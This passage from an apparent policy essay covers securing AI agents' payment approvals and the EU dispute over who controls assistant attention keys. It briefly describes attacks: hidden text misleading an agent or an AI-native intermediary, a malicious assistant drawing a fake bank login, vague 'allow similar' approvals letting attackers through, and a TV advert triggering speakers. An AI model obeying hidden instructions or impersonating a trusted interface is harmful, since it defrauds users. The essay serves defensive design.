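A wake word can't serve as an attention key, because anyone can say it. In a response to an EU consultation, Apple (2026) cited a 2017 Burger King television advert that said "OK Google" to activate viewers' Google Home speakers. Apple also warned that outside developers could choose wake words that sound like a competitor's, much as researchers gave Alexa skills names that sounded like those of existing skills.

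A physical button on the speaker would be harder to trigger from a distance. The speaker could then read the payment aloud. But a recording could imitate its voice, so approval should still go through an enrolled device.

For blind users, a protected screen is useless unless something reads it aloud, so the operating system's own screen reader would have to work there. Allowing other companies' accessibility tools would accommodate more people but add risk, since an imposter could exploit software that reads the screen and presses buttons. Users who can't press several keys at once need a single button or switch with the same protection, because an attention key they can't use will push them back to ordinary windows. People who can't reliably copy a long account number might prefer a list of approved payees, or a relative who confirms new ones. These ideas need testing with the people they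 are meant to help.

### How often should the agent ask?

The payment example took a key press, an account number and a fingerprint. Those steps are tolerable when sending 4,200 euros to a stranger but too much for buying a bus ticket. Security specialists worry about consent fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them because there are so many. *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026), a post by two of Google's Android security managers, quotes Ashwini Rao of the security company Eydle, who considers the problem far worse with agents because their tasks have so many steps. The post gives no measurements.

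Limits can replace most of the requests. If the user lets an agent spend up to 50 euros a day for a week, a thief who takes over the agent can steal at most 350 euros before the permission expires. A higher limit means fewer interruptions and a larger possible loss. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish its task.

The limits have to be specific. "Up to 50 euros a day at this supermarket" is safer than "purchases like this one", because a vague "allow similar" option can let an attacker through, as it did in the approval-card tests.

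### What companies offer by late 2026

Operating system makers have built parts of the channel. Windows has an attention key, Ctrl+Alt+Delete, but it doesn't open an agent. Apple's Private Cloud Compute comes close to providing a fixed identity and stopping on failure, but it covers only Apple's own service.

Most of the announced work concerns signed instructions and payments. AP2's trusted surface in principle meets the requirement for trusted rendering, but AP2 lets a single company play every role in a purchase, so the agent's provider may also run the screen that checks the agent. Such a screen helps if hidden text misleads the agent, but not if the provider is dishonest. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* identifies forged mandates and pressure on the agent as weaknesses, and recommends keeping the keys in hardware.

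Mastercard and Google have also developed Verifiable Intent, a format for proving what a user authorised. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that it links the user to a cryptographic key, often one held by their device, and records the limits they set. The shop and the card issuer can each check the part they need without relying on the agent company's private records.

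Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance group that is developing both designs. The first chairs of the alliance's agent authentication group came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. In September, the alliance's chief executive wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that there was still no reliable way to confirm who or what is behind an agent's transaction.

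Some hardware is already on sale or close to it. *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company Token has introduced fingerprint authentication for agents and that Microsoft has expanded its security controls for businesses' agents. The FIDO Alliance website highlights a report on YubiKey 5.8, which offers hardware-backed authorisation for agents' work. A YubiKey has no screen, so it can't provide trusted rendering by itself.

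AI companies that don't make an operating system can't provide an attention key or a protected display by themselves. Claude for Chrome, for example, is an extension, so it has to use whatever space the browser gives it. After tests in early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advised particular caution with it because it can add code to web pages. To give users a protected way to reach their agents, these companies need help from Apple, Google or Microsoft, which have competing assistants.

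### Who should control the attention key?

The dispute is most advanced in the European Union, where the Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to give competitors the same access to their operating systems as their own services have. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission applied this rule to AI assistants on Android. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google has until August 1, 2027 to let users open a rival assistant by holding the home button or saying its wake word. A year later, several assistants must be able to listen for their own wake words at once.

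The case for opening the button to rival assistants rests on competition. The Commission found that Google's Gemini had almost exclusive use of many key features on a system that about 60 percent of Europe's mobile users have. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, describes the button and the wake word as the gate to competition, since people rarely use an assistant that is harder to reach than the built-in one. A secure key that opened only Gemini would increase its advantage by making every rival look less trustworthy.

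Apple and Google argue that security requires the platform owner to stay in charge. Apple calls the operating system the only layer that can enforce protections across a whole device. In its response to the Commission's draft rules, Apple also warned that an assistant opened with the button could draw over the user's banking app and would receive a screenshot that could help it copy the app's design. A malicious assistant could then display a fake login box on top of the bank's real app.

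Apple proposed an alternative for its own devices, a "Trusted System Agent" that would stand between rival assistants and the phone. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), the company offered to introduce it over 18 months, and the Commission refused. Apple then withheld its new Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU. MacRumors (2026) reports that the Commission gives a different account, in which Apple couldn't develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards and asked for a blanket exemption instead.

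Apple's idea would fit the specification above in one respect, because rivals would get equivalent ways to be opened and the operating system would still check their requests. But Apple described the intermediary as "AI-native", and if a language model decides which requests are safe, hidden text might mislead it too. AP2 bans language models from the trusted surface for this reason. Apple could avoid the problem by having fixed code compose the final confirmations.

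Both companies have a commercial reason to keep control because each has an assistant to promote. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* points out that Apple is still releasing Siri AI in Europe on the Mac, where outside software has long had more freedom. That weakens the claim that open access is intolerable, although people carry their phones everywhere and often use them to approve payments.

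The Commission accepted some of the security argument. Google may require certification before an assistant can use five sensitive features, such as operating other apps through the screen. Google must accept applications from May 2027, and each assessment may take no more than four weeks. But the home button and the wake word aren't among the five features, so a fake assistant could apparently take over the button without certification if the user agreed.

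The companies and their critics disagree about how much power Google keeps. Kleidermacher and Liderman complain that outside certifiers could approve an assistant without any oversight by Google, and that users must be able to bypass the protections altogether. The first complaint is hard to reconcile with Wolters Kluwer's reading of the decision, in which Google approves the certifiers and can revoke certificates. The second, if accurate, is more serious, because a bypass lets users continue after a check fails, and a scammer can talk someone through it on the phone.

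These positions are easier to reconcile if the platform owner controls how the key works but not which agent it opens. The operating system would receive the signal, check the agent's identity and draw a frame showing the agent's verified name. The user could choose any agent with a certified identity, and Gemini or Siri would have to pass the same checks. An open standard could make the frame and the checks work the same way on every phone. The FIDO Alliance's published aims cover authorisation, authentication and payments, but not how a person summons an agent. The Commission's decision leaves the technical details to Google, so such a frame may be possible on Android if it doesn't add unnecessary steps for users of rival agents.

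If a certified agent turns out to be malicious, someone also has to remove it, possibly within hours. The decision lets Google suspend an assistant's access to the sensitive features if it has consistent evidence of serious harm. Wolters Kluwer objects that Google alone would judge the evidence, without a clear legal standard, and that Google's automated abuse detection has made mistakes before. An independent body could review each suspension within days, so that Google could act quickly without making the final decision about a competitor.
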